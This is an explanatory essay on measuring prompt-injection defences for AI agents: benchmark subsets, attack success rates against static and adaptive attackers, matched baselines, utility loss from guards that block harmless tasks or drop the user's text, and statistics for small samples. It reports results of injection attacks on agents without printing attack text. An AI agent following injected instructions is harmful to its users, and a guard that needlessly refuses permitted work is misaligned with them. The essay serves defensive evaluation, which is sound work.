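| 10% | 1% | 90% | 9 points | 90 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 90% | 0.9 points | 9 |

The relative figure is still useful for judging how a defence might do against a stronger attack, if enough attacks succeeded against the baseline. The absolute figure measures how much the defence achieved in this test.

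*Enmo Safety* (2026) tests Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without an external safety harness, using 25 items per benchmark and three runs of each. Injection success fell from 8.0% to 0.0% with the harness. This is a relative reduction of 100%, but it is equivalent to only two items and wasn't statistically significant. With the final version of the harness, the model also complied with 2.7% of disguised or direct harmful requests, up from none without it. The combined rate of unsafe results was 1.8% in both conditions.

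Blocked calls can add some evidence when ASR can't fall any further. Kodathala's gateway stopped seven tool calls that would have served the attacker, including payments and two password changes. This shows that the models sometimes tried to follow the injections and that the gateway's rules worked when they did. The gateway may still have prevented fewer than seven successful attacks, because several calls can come from one case if an agent tries again after a refusal, and some goals need more than one call. Kodathala also notes that any system with the same list of approved payees would have blocked these calls. The log would be more informative if it recorded the case behind each blocked call and whether the call would have completed the attacker's goal.

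A guard can also reduce utility without preventing any attacks. Mayoral-Vilches gave the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-4B 165 documents containing injections and asked it to extract three facts from each. The model completed all 165 tasks and made no extra tool requests. With a guard that blocked 21 of the documents, it completed 144 tasks and again made no extra tool requests.

A near-zero baseline can also come from a weak static attack, as it did with GPT-5 Mini in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent, but with up to 64 adaptive attempts per task, ASR rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%. The original injections also ranked the agents misleadingly. GPT-5.5 looked safer than Claude Sonnet 5, at 0.49% against 2.05%, but after adaptation its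 ASR was 65.23%, against 30.66% for Sonnet 5.

### Less work, fewer attacks

An indirect injection succeeds only if the agent reads it, follows it and keeps working long enough to carry out the attacker's goal. A defence that makes the agent stop early can therefore lower ASR without recognising any attacks.

Mayoral-Vilches measured this on 32 AgentDojo tasks from all four suites. A 4-billion-parameter security model ran each task once without an attack and twice with an injection. The test compared the unguarded agent with three guards. Each guard checked tool results and any action that would change something. The fast guard is a classifier inside the model that gives a verdict without generating text, while the slow guard has the model write its verdict.

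| Guard | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 of 64 | 23 of 32 |
| Fast | 4 of 64 | 13 of 32 |
| Slow | 2 of 64 | 22 of 32 |

The third guard, a fixed set of text patterns, stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks with it, compared with 42 without a guard. Only 16 attacks had succeeded in the unguarded runs, so in at least 8 of the 24 lost tasks, the unguarded agent had resisted the injection and finished the user's work. The guard was also tested against only two fixed families of attack.

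A guard can lower ASR without losing as many harmless tasks as the fast guard did. The slow guard stopped more attacks and lost one harmless task instead of ten.

The number of harmless tasks lost per attack prevented depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an attacker targets 100 of every 10,000 tasks (an invented rate). At the measured rates, the fast guard would prevent about 19 successful attacks and lose about 3,100 harmless tasks, or about 165 per attack prevented. The slow guard would prevent about 22 attacks and lose about 310 harmless tasks, or about 14 per attack prevented. A company might accept either loss if a successful attack could empty its bank account, but would probably accept neither if the worst outcome were an unwanted calendar entry.

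A developer has to measure utility and ASR on the same user tasks in every arm. PIPETTE's stress subset, for instance, had much easier user tasks than AgentDojo as a whole. A developer who tested the defended agent on such a subset and the undefended one on the full benchmark could report a gain in utility even if the defence had lowered it.

### Plotting ASR against utility

These trade-offs are easier to see on a chart with utility on the horizontal axis and ASR on the vertical axis. Each arm is one point, and an arrow runs from each matched baseline to its defended version. The best systems are at the bottom right. Benign utility and utility under attack need separate charts because a defence can affect them differently.

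It also helps to draw a straight line from the undefended point to the bottom-left corner, where the agent does nothing and no attack succeeds. This line shows what would happen if a useless defence refused tasks at random. If it refuses a share f of all runs before the agent starts, then:

ASR = (1 − f) × undefended ASR

utility = (1 − f) × undefended utility

A defence whose point lies on this line does no better than switching the agent off some of the time. In Mayoral-Vilches's test, the agent completed 13 harmless tasks with the fast guard. Random refusal that left it completing the same number would cut ASR from 25% to about 14%. The fast guard's ASR was 6.3%, so it did pick out attacks to some extent, even though it also stopped the agent from completing many harmless tasks. At the slow guard's utility, random refusal would leave an ASR of about 24%, compared with the guard's 3.1%.

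One system is better than another on both measures if its point is lower and further to the right. The slow guard beats the fast one on both, but it doesn't beat the unguarded agent, which completed one more harmless task, so choosing between those two involves a trade-off. *EvoSafeHarness* reports 82.8% utility at an ASR of 0.0% on AgentDojo, twice CaMeL's utility at the same ASR, but these figures come from the system's own developers.

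An unprotected model can also beat a defended one on both measures. Mayoral-Vilches ran the same tasks on alias3-max, a much larger hosted model, without a guard. The agent encountered all 64 injections and followed none, while completing 28 of the 32 harmless tasks and 56 of the 64 attacked ones. That is better than the small model did with either the fast or the slow guard. The larger model also had a higher output limit and used some reasoning, so size alone may not explain the gap. A buyer could reasonably prefer the larger model on these results, but the slow guard could still be useful to someone who has to run a small model on their own computer.

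Standard utility scores can miss some of the damage a defense does. Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense*, tested whether models that ignore an injected instruction still treat its text as data. If a user asks for a translation of several reviews and one contains an instruction, a faithful translation should include the instruction. A model that drops it is secure but has left out part of the user's text, and a reader may not notice because the translation is still fluent.

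Their benchmark has 1,168 examples of translation, editing, extraction and counting. It measures security as the share of injections the model doesn't execute, and fidelity as the share of examples where it keeps the content the task needs. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with no defence and with two defences that other teams had published:

| Defence | Security | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.9% | 92.3% |
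| SecAlign | 99.3% | 73.9% |
| DefensiveTokens | 98.1% | 46.3% |

The two defences look almost equal on security, but DefensiveTokens discards far more of the user's data. None of the 48 combinations of model and defence scored high on both measures. The tasks involve text rather than tool use, so agents may lose more or less data. Training can reduce this loss. After Hermon and colleagues trained a SecAlign model to prefer keeping such text, its fidelity on editing tasks rose from 46.5% to 83.2%, even though the training included no editing examples. Security stayed above 99%.

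## What a small number of cases can prove

Even with valid cases and the right baseline, a test can mislead by chance, and many published tests cover only 20 to 80 cases. Statistics can be used to estimate how much chance alone might have changed the result, though not to fix an invalid test.

### Intervals for a success rate

Suppose an attack succeeds in 8 of 80 cases. The measured attack success rate (ASR) is 10%, but another 80 cases of the same kind would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the underlying rate, here about 5% to 18%. If testers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns against the common mistake of thinking that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying in one particular interval.

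The "true rate" needs a definition too. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a measured ASR as an estimate of the success rate over a wider set of attacks and goals, which the tester should specify. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, similarly treats a benchmark's questions as if they were drawn from a much larger pool. A developer who runs all 949 AgentDojo cases has sampled the whole benchmark, so the interval applies to similar cases that the benchmark could have included.

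The usual formula for the interval relies on the normal distribution, where n is the number of cases:

ASR ± 1.96 × √(ASR × (1 − ASR) ÷ n)

This formula works badly near zero. If no attack succeeds, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the test had proved the agent invulnerable. If one attack in 80 succeeds, the interval runs from −1.2% to 3.7%, even though ASR can't be negative. The intervals can also miss the true rate too often when it isn't near zero. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They agree with Miller that the formula works for benchmarks with thousands of questions.

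An exact calculation solves the problem at zero. If the true ASR is p, the chance that all n independent attacks fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper end of the exact 95% interval is the value of p at which that chance falls to 2.5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

| Independent cases, no successful attacks | Upper bound on the true ASR |
|---|---|
| 20 | 16.8% |
| 80 | 4.5% |
| 949 | 0.39% |

No attack succeeded in Kodathala's 20 Banking cases, but that result is still compatible with an ASR of about one in six. Exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which adjusts the normal formula for small samples. The Wilson upper bound here is 16.1%, so choosing between the exact and Wilson intervals matters much less than avoiding the normal formula.

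These bounds account only for chance variation, and only for the attack that was tested. The static attack by Nasr and colleagues never succeeded in 80 cases on undefended GPT-5 Mini, which gives an upper bound of 4.5% on its success rate, but their adaptive attack reached 75%.

### Cases that share a task

The exact bound assumes independent cases, but many AgentDojo cases share a user task. In Workspace, each user task appears in 14 cases. If the agent always gets stuck on one task, the attack may fail in all 14 of its cases, and the tester learns less than from 14 cases with unrelated tasks.

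Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of cases per user task. The intraclass correlation, ρ (rho), is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 when cases with the same user task are no more alike than any others, and 1 when they always have the same result. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective number of cases, which is the number of independent cases that would be equally informative.

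AgentDojo has 949 cases and 97 user tasks, so m is about 9.78. With an assumed ρ of 0.3:

design effect = 1 + 8.78 × 0.3 ≈ 3.64

effective cases = 949 ÷ 3.64 ≈ 261

The untrained model in the SecOPD paper had an attack success rate (ASR) of 26.7%, and the margin of error on that figure would grow from 2.8 to 5.4 percentage points.

The right value of ρ varies greatly between benchmarks. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) estimated it at 0.74 for a maths benchmark with many versions of each question, and at 0.037 for coding tasks from the same software project. Neither benchmark involves injections, so the table only illustrates how much the assumed value matters.

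| Assumed ρ | Effective cases out of 949 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 949 |
| 0.037 | 716 |
| 0.3 | 261 |
| 0.74 | 127 |
| 1 | 97 |

A tester who has the result of every case can instead calculate a clustered standard error, which estimates the effect of shared tasks from the data. Miller found that this tripled the margin of error on a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage.

AgentDojo's cases also share just 35 attacker goals, so each goal appears in about 27 cases on average, and CAISI found that some goals were much easier to achieve than others. If we group the cases by goal instead of user task and again assume a ρ of 0.3, the effective number of cases is only about 107. A full analysis would account for both shared user tasks and shared goals.

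A tester with a small budget should therefore spread the cases over as many user tasks and goals as possible. Eight user tasks with ten goals each give 80 cases, but these count as only about 22 effective cases if ρ is 0.3. Eighty user tasks with one goal each would avoid that loss, although the cases would still share goals. Narisetty and colleagues' 160 cases used 24 user tasks, which gives about 59 effective cases at the same ρ.

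If no attack succeeds, the tester can't estimate ρ. The estimate is the variation between tasks divided by the total variation, and both are zero when every attack fails. The tester therefore can't tell whether 949 failures amount to 949 independent results or only 97. The upper bound on ASR is 0.39% in the first case and 3.7% in the second.

Testers can publish both bounds. Alternatively, they can take ρ from the undefended runs or an earlier test, but a defence may change which tasks are vulnerable. Qiu cautions that ρ depends on the model as well as the benchmark.

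Estimates based on a few tasks are unreliable even when some attacks succeed. When Qiu drew 100 maths problems from ten question templates, the 95% intervals from a standard method that resamples whole templates contained the true score only 85% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues found similar failures with clustered standard errors on small samples. A Bayesian model that accounted for differences between tasks did better in their simulations.

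### Two systems on the same cases

When a developer runs a defended stack and an API on the same cases, the results are usually correlated, because a case that is easy to attack on one is often easy to attack on the other. The ordinary formula for comparing two rates assumes the results are independent, so it usually overstates the uncertainty in the difference. A paired test compares the systems case by case, which largely cancels out differences in difficulty that affect both.

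For results that are either success or failure, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend McNemar's test. Suppose the same attack runs once per case on an API and a defended stack:

| 80 invented cases | Attack succeeds on the stack | Attack fails on the stack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds on the API | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Attack fails on the API | 2 | 54 | 56 |
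| Total | 8 | 72 | 80 |

ASR is 30% for the API and 10% for the stack. McNemar's test ignores the 60 cases in which both systems had the same result and looks only at the 20 in which they differed. If the systems were equally vulnerable, each of those 20 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 2, in either direction, is:

p = 2 × (1 + 20 + 190) ÷ 2²⁰ ≈ 0.0004

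The numbers in brackets count the ways to get zero, one or two heads in 20 tosses. Such a small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the difference, but the harness or model could still have caused it instead of the defence.

This test requires the result of each case, because the same totals can give different p-values. If an API fails in 24 cases and a stack fails in 8, the p-value is 0.007 when they have no failures in common, and 0.00003 when the API also fails in all 8 of the cases where the stack fails.

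Even a perfect defence can't produce a significant result on McNemar's test if attacks succeed in five or fewer cases on the unprotected API. If the defence stops five attacks and no new ones succeed, p is 0.0625, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. If it stops six, p is 0.031. The same limit applies to matched baselines, such as undefended Llama-3.1-8B in the PIPETTE test, where one adaptive attack succeeded only three times.

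A developer can estimate the necessary number of cases before starting. For a paired comparison with one run per case, Miller's formula amounts to:

n = 7.85 × V ÷ d²

Here d is the difference the developer wants to detect, and V is the variance of the case-by-case differences. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the 0.05 significance threshold. Suppose a defence lowers ASR from 10% to 5% (invented figures). The attack succeeds only on the API in 6% of cases and only on the stack in 1%. V is then 0.06 + 0.01 − 0.05² = 0.0675, and the developer needs about 212 independent cases, so 80 would be too few.

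Pairing doesn't remove the problem of shared tasks. If the 18 cases that favour the stack all came from two user tasks, the evidence would be much weaker than a p-value of 0.0004 suggests. One solution is to calculate each user task's ASR on both systems and compare the systems task by task. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of unnecessary work by coding agents, similarly keeps all the runs from a pair of related tasks together in its tests.

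### Repeated runs

Repeated runs show how much an agent's score varies by chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents ten times each on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between an agent's best and worst run was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero didn't remove it. An improvement of two or three points in a single run could therefore be noise.

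Repeated runs can answer two different questions. The mean over repeats estimates how often one attempt succeeds, whereas an attacker who can try again cares about the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Two agents can have the same mean and very different risks from repeated attempts:

| Invented agent, 100 cases | Chance of success per attempt | Mean ASR | At least one success in 5 attempts |
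|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% in every case | 20% | 67% |
| B | 100% in 20 cases, 0% in the other 80 | 20% | 20% |

In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting the worst case and the frequency of serious failures as well as the mean. A developer should also use the same measure for the defended agent and the unprotected model. Chouldechova and colleagues liken using different measures to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

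More repeats don't replace more tasks, because they reduce only one source of uncertainty. Mustahsan and colleagues divide the variance of a mean score into two parts:

variance = B ÷ n + W ÷ (n × r)

The variance of the average result is B/n + W/(nr), where B is the variance between tasks, W is the variance between runs of the same task, n is the number of tasks and r is the number of runs per task. Adding runs per task shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both. With 400 runs and B five times as large as W, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. On AgentDojo, new cases should use new user tasks where possible, because cases that share a user task are related.

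Many tasks also give the same result on every run. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent failed 83 tasks every time and solved 10 every time, so its results varied on only the other 35. Repeating runs is more useful when behaviour is less stable. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), about 54% of the variance in agents' scores came from differences between runs of the same setup.

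The worst mistake is to count every repeat as a new case. Suppose, as an invented example, that a tester runs 20 cases five times each and no attack succeeds. Treating these as 100 independent cases gives an upper bound of 3.6% on the attack success rate. But if each case would always end the same way, the 80 repeats add no information, and the bound is still 16.8%.

Counting repeated runs of the same task as separate results can also make a difference between two systems look significant when it isn't. *AgentRewind* (2026) avoids this by averaging the runs of each task before comparing systems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) does the same in a comparison with five tasks and three repeats, which leaves five paired results rather than fifteen. The difference it found wasn't statistically significant.

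### Reporting the best of many subsets

A developer who tests many subsets and publishes only the best can make a weak defence look strong. Suppose an attack on a defended agent has a 20% chance of success in each case, and the developer tests ten separate subsets of 20 independent cases (invented figures). There is about a 51% chance that at least one subset has an ASR of 5% or less. A reader who saw only that subset would think the agent's ASR was at most a quarter of its true value.

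Significance tests have the same weakness. Testing a defence on five models and four suites gives 20 comparisons. If the defence does nothing and the comparisons are independent, there is up to a 64% chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05. Some of these false positives would make the defence look harmful, but there is still up to a 40% chance that at least one makes it look helpful.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so 20 tests require a p-value of 0.0025 or less. The McNemar p-value of 0.0004 would pass even if it were the smallest of 20. Holm's method, which is less strict, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 20, the next with 0.05 ÷ 19 and so on, stopping at the first that fails. *AgentRewind* applies Holm's method to 12 tests and *ParanoiaEval* to eight.

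Any such correction has to count the developer's unpublished tests, and a reader usually can't know how many there were. A developer can avoid this problem by naming the main comparison before seeing any results. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), a study of when agents should act or hold back, set its criteria and thresholds in advance.

If the developer later finds a promising subset, they can test the defence again on new cases of the same kind. Drawing new random subsets from the old results isn't enough. *Agents' Last Doubt* treats the spread between such subsets only as a measure of how much the result depends on the split, because every split reuses the same tasks.

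## A report that readers can check

This section follows an invented evaluation from raw counts to a published claim. A company sells an agent with a built-in defence and wants to report its ASR on AgentDojo 1.2.1. It can't run all 949 pairs of user task and attacker goal, so before the first run it draws 190 at random, in proportion to the size of each suite: 112 from Workspace, 29 from Banking, 28 from Travel and 21 from Slack.

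The company runs each pair once in each of three arms: a plain API loop, its own harness with the defence off, and its own harness with the defence on. All three use the same model and static attack. The company also runs the benchmark's 97 user tasks in each arm with no attack.

### From counts to rates

In the defended arm, the harness crashes in ten cases before the agent can read the injection. The company drops those ten cases from all three arms, so that every ASR covers the same 180 cases.

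| Arm (all results invented) | Successful attacks | ASR | 95% interval | Harmless tasks completed | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain API | 45 of 180 | 25.0% | 19.2% to 31.8% | 68 of 97 | 70% |
| Defence off | 27 of 180 | 15.0% | 10.5% to 20.9% | 66 of 97 | 68% |
| Defence on | 5 of 180 | 2.8% | 1.2% to 6.3% | 59 of 97 | 61% |

These are Wilson intervals, and shared user tasks and attacker goals probably make the real uncertainty larger.

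The finished agent's ASR is 22.2 points (89%) lower than the plain API's and 12.2 points (81%) lower than that of the same harness with the defence off. The second difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if none of the 5 cases that failed with the defence on were among the 27 that failed with it off, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.0001. The defence also does much better than refusing tasks at random, which would lower ASR only to 13.4% for the same loss of utility.

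The ten crashes make the size of the effect less certain, so the company can't be sure that the defence stopped four attacks in five. Over all 190 cases, the defended ASR is 2.6% (5 ÷ 190) if all ten attacks would have failed and 7.9% (15 ÷ 190) if all ten would have succeeded. The other two arms ran those ten cases without crashing, so the company has their results. If two of the ten attacks succeeded with the defence off, the matched baseline over all 190 cases is 15.3%, and the defence cut it by between 48% and 83%.

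Readers also need to know which suites the crashes came from. If all ten were in Slack, only 11 of its 21 cases would remain, and Slack's share of the sample would fall from 11% to 6%. The company would then have to weight each suite's ASR by the suite's size to estimate the result for the whole benchmark.

### Two headlines from the same counts

The company could truthfully calculate every number behind this headline:

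> Our defence cuts successful prompt injections by 89%.

The headline is misleading because it omits the arm with the defence off. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 5, but they had already fallen by 18 with the change of harness, before the defence was switched on. The claim would be fairer if the headline said "our agent" instead of "our defence" and named the plain API as the baseline.

"Our defence blocks 97% of attacks" would be worse. It is true that 175 of the 180 attacks failed, but 153 of them also failed with the defence off. An honest version needs a little more room:

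> We tested our agent on 180 of AgentDojo's 949 cases, chosen at random beforehand. A fixed attack succeeded in 2.8% of them, compared with 15.0% with our defence off and 25.0% for the same model in a simple API loop. The defence also lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 68% to 61%. Ten more cases crashed, and including them would put the attack success rate between 2.6% (if all ten attacks failed) and 7.9% (if all ten succeeded).

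The words "a fixed attack" matter because these results say little about an attacker who revises failed injections.

### What to publish with the headline

Readers can't verify even the honest version without the details behind it. Each item in the table lets them spot a particular kind of error.

| What to publish | Error it exposes |
|---|---|
| Versions of the benchmark and its software package | Two teams ran different cases under the same benchmark name |
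| List of case numbers | The subset omits a suite or relies on a few tasks and goals |
| Selection rule and the date of the final list | The developer picked cases after seeing where the defence did well |
| Exclusions in each arm, with reasons | The arms cover different cases, or harness failures count as failed attacks |
| Model identifiers and run dates | The provider changed the model between the baseline and the defended run |
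| Harness, system prompt and tools in each arm | The harness stopped attacks that the developer credits to the defence |
| Attack, number of tries and feedback in each arm | The attack was weak, or the attacker tried harder against one arm |
| Result and trace of every case | Injections never reached the agent, or the scorer misjudged its actions |
| Who ran the test, and their ties to the developer | The tester gains from a good result or helped tune the defence on these cases |

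A trace is the record of what the agent read and did during a run. Shaw's audit found that the harness had counted 39 attacks it never planted, so percentages alone aren't enough. Traces can also reveal harm that a score leaves out. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes customer-service tests in which agents' most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The researchers found this by reading the traces, and they argue that the final accuracy scores could not have revealed it.

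The date of the benchmark matters as well as the date of the model if the tasks depend on anything outside the tester's control. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, no longer worked because live websites had changed. This made one agent's success rate on those tasks 28 percentage points too low. AgentDojo avoids the problem by using simulated websites, but an injection benchmark that used live pages could show a falling ASR only because the pages had moved.

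Comparison with old baselines can also make a new product look better than it is. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, note that AI companies have sometimes compared their models with outdated scores from competitors. A developer could do the same by taking an API's ASR from a two-year-old leaderboard entry.

### When the choice came after the results

Suppose the company looks at its 180 results, notices that no attack succeeded in Banking with the defence on, and wants to advertise the agent to banks. It can report the Banking result, but it should give the result for all 180 cases first and say that it singled out Banking after seeing the results. It should also say which other groups of cases it examined.

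To make a firmer claim, the company has to freeze the defence and run new cases in every arm. It drew 29 of the 144 banking pairs, so 115 remain. But the suite combines only 16 user tasks with 9 attacker goals, so nearly every new pair will reuse a task or goal that the company has already seen. Fresh tasks or a second banking benchmark would give stronger evidence. If the company had already run all 949 pairs, it would need another benchmark because no unused cases would remain.

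A developer can choose cases for a stress subset based on earlier results, provided it labels the subset as such. It should report which model and attack it used for screening, how many cases it screened, and what rule it used to select the subset from the results. The baseline still has to come from a new undefended run.

Some developers revise the list of cases several times, for instance after finding that an agent loops in one suite. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators who refine their prompts or scoring between runs to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. With a similar log for the list of cases, readers could see whether each revision happened to help the defence.

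### What current guidance asks for

STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has the clearest rule on partial runs. It has 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. For partial credit, a report must state how many items the model faced. For full credit, a report on a partial run must also give the number of items in the original test and explain how the evaluators chose the subset (for example, at random). By this rule, "180 cases" would earn the company half a point, and the honest headline would earn a full point. The report itself must contain the information, so a link to another paper wouldn't count.

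STREAM calls for human results as a baseline or, if there are none, an explanation and another point of comparison. A separate criterion covers tests under different conditions, such as different levels of safeguards. A developer could meet it by reporting a run with the defence off, or by stating that it did no such test and explaining why. STREAM therefore encourages a matched baseline without requiring one. It grades only how clearly a report describes a test, so a report on a badly designed test can still get full marks. McCaslin and colleagues wrote this version for chemical and biological benchmarks, though they expect much of it to apply in other fields.

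Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist mainly covers whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* has 13 items on reporting, which call for measures of statistical significance such as confidence intervals, results from a non-AI baseline such as human experts, and results from a trivial agent such as one that does nothing. They also cover whether the benchmark tests a model or an agent framework, which is close to the difference between an API and a defended stack. None of the items covers how a tester chose a subset or calls for a run with a defence off.

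The trivial agent is useful and easy to add to the results table. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, more than an agent based on GPT-4o, because some tasks were impossible and the right outcome was to change nothing. On an injection benchmark, such an agent would beat the company's 2.8%, so including it would remind readers to look at utility too.

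The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, has drafted broader guidance called AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The practices are voluntary and cover AI agents as well as language models. According to the Princeton comment, the draft asks evaluators to analyse uncertainty, document test settings and qualify their claims. It also suggests that they "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results" and treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

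Item-level results would show readers which cases the company ran, but not why it chose them. The Princeton comment mentions no specific rule in the AI 800-2 draft on partial runs or undefended baselines, so a developer that claims to follow the draft should name the practices it followed and state its selection rule and baseline separately.

The International Network's document builds on the NIST draft and treats the choice of items as part of the test's design. It advises evaluators to balance statistical power against their budget when deciding how many items to run, but says researchers haven't settled whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice. For comparisons between AI and other approaches, it recommends validated, statistically sound baselines. Its formal scope excludes agent tests and adversarial tests, although it says its practices apply to many agent tests.

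Two surveys of agents give advice closer to injection testing. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that security claims include task performance, attack results, the model and harness versions, the agent's permissions, the inference budget and the exact trust boundary. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing against both attackers who ignore the defence and those who adapt to it, and reporting false positives for every defence. The invented evaluation would not meet the second survey's recommendations because it used only a static attack.

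A developer could satisfy both STREAM and the checklist while publishing only the comparison with an API. The matched baseline therefore depends on developers choosing to run it, or on buyers asking for it.

### Training on published cases

Developers may train on published cases, after which the benchmark measures memory more than resistance to attack. Publishing a list of AgentDojo case numbers adds fairly little to this risk, because the tasks and goals have been public since 2024. The list does reveal which 190 pairs count, so a company that used the same list for every release could end up tuning its defence to those pairs. It can avoid this by drawing a new list for each release.

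The company can also keep the list private until testing is over and still prove that the list didn't change. Before the first run, it publishes a hash, a short string that software calculates from the list file. After testing, it publishes the file, and anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. The hash doesn't prove that the company never tried the cases in secret beforehand. To rule that out, the company could announce its sampling code and the date of a future public lottery, then use the winning numbers to seed the random draw.

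The objection is stronger for newly written attacks. Once they are public, a developer can train a filter to recognise their wording, and attackers can copy them. Shaw and Gray Swan are both holding some of theirs back. The checklist's remedy is a private, held-out test set. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. It is starting with models that process images and text, so it doesn't yet offer a test for defended agents.

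Outsiders can't check private cases for faults like those Shaw found. STREAM offers a compromise for sensitive details, in which the developer shows them to an independent party and publishes that party's statement about them. For an injection test, the independent party would need the code and traces as well as the list of attacks. Meanwhile, the developer could publish each run's tool calls and outcome with the injected text removed, then release the full cases when a newer set replaces them.

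### The cost to a small team

Small teams, not just large companies, can fill in most of the table with little work, because a working harness already has the case numbers, model identifiers, prompts and logs. McCaslin and colleagues tried not to ask for much more work than a rigorous evaluation already involves. When they wrote sample answers, a few sentences were enough for many criteria, and they supply a three-page template. A small team could fit the first five rows of the table into a paragraph below its results.

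The extra arm costs little for a static attack. Each arm in the invented evaluation takes 287 runs, 190 with an attack and 97 without, which would cost roughly $10 to $100 at the 3 to 34 cents per task in *CRM-Agent-Bench*. An adaptive attack costs more. SecPO's released code covers 80 cases for under $200, so three arms of 190 cases would cost up to about $1,400 at that price. A team that can't afford this should cut the number of cases before it cuts the matched baseline. Fewer cases give a wider interval, which readers can see and allow for, but no statistical method can recover the defence's effect if the team never ran the agent with the defence switched off.

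The objection is more convincing for staff time and trade secrets. Someone has to remove private data from the traces, and a company may regard its system prompt as part of its product. STREAM would let the company show such material to an outside party instead of publishing it, but a small firm may struggle to find one. The International Network notes that third-party evaluators are often short of resources. A company that cannot find an outside party can withhold the prompt, say so, and publish the tools, step limits and per-case results for both versions of its harness. Readers could then check the counts and the choice of cases, though they would have to take the company's word that only the defence changed between the two versions.
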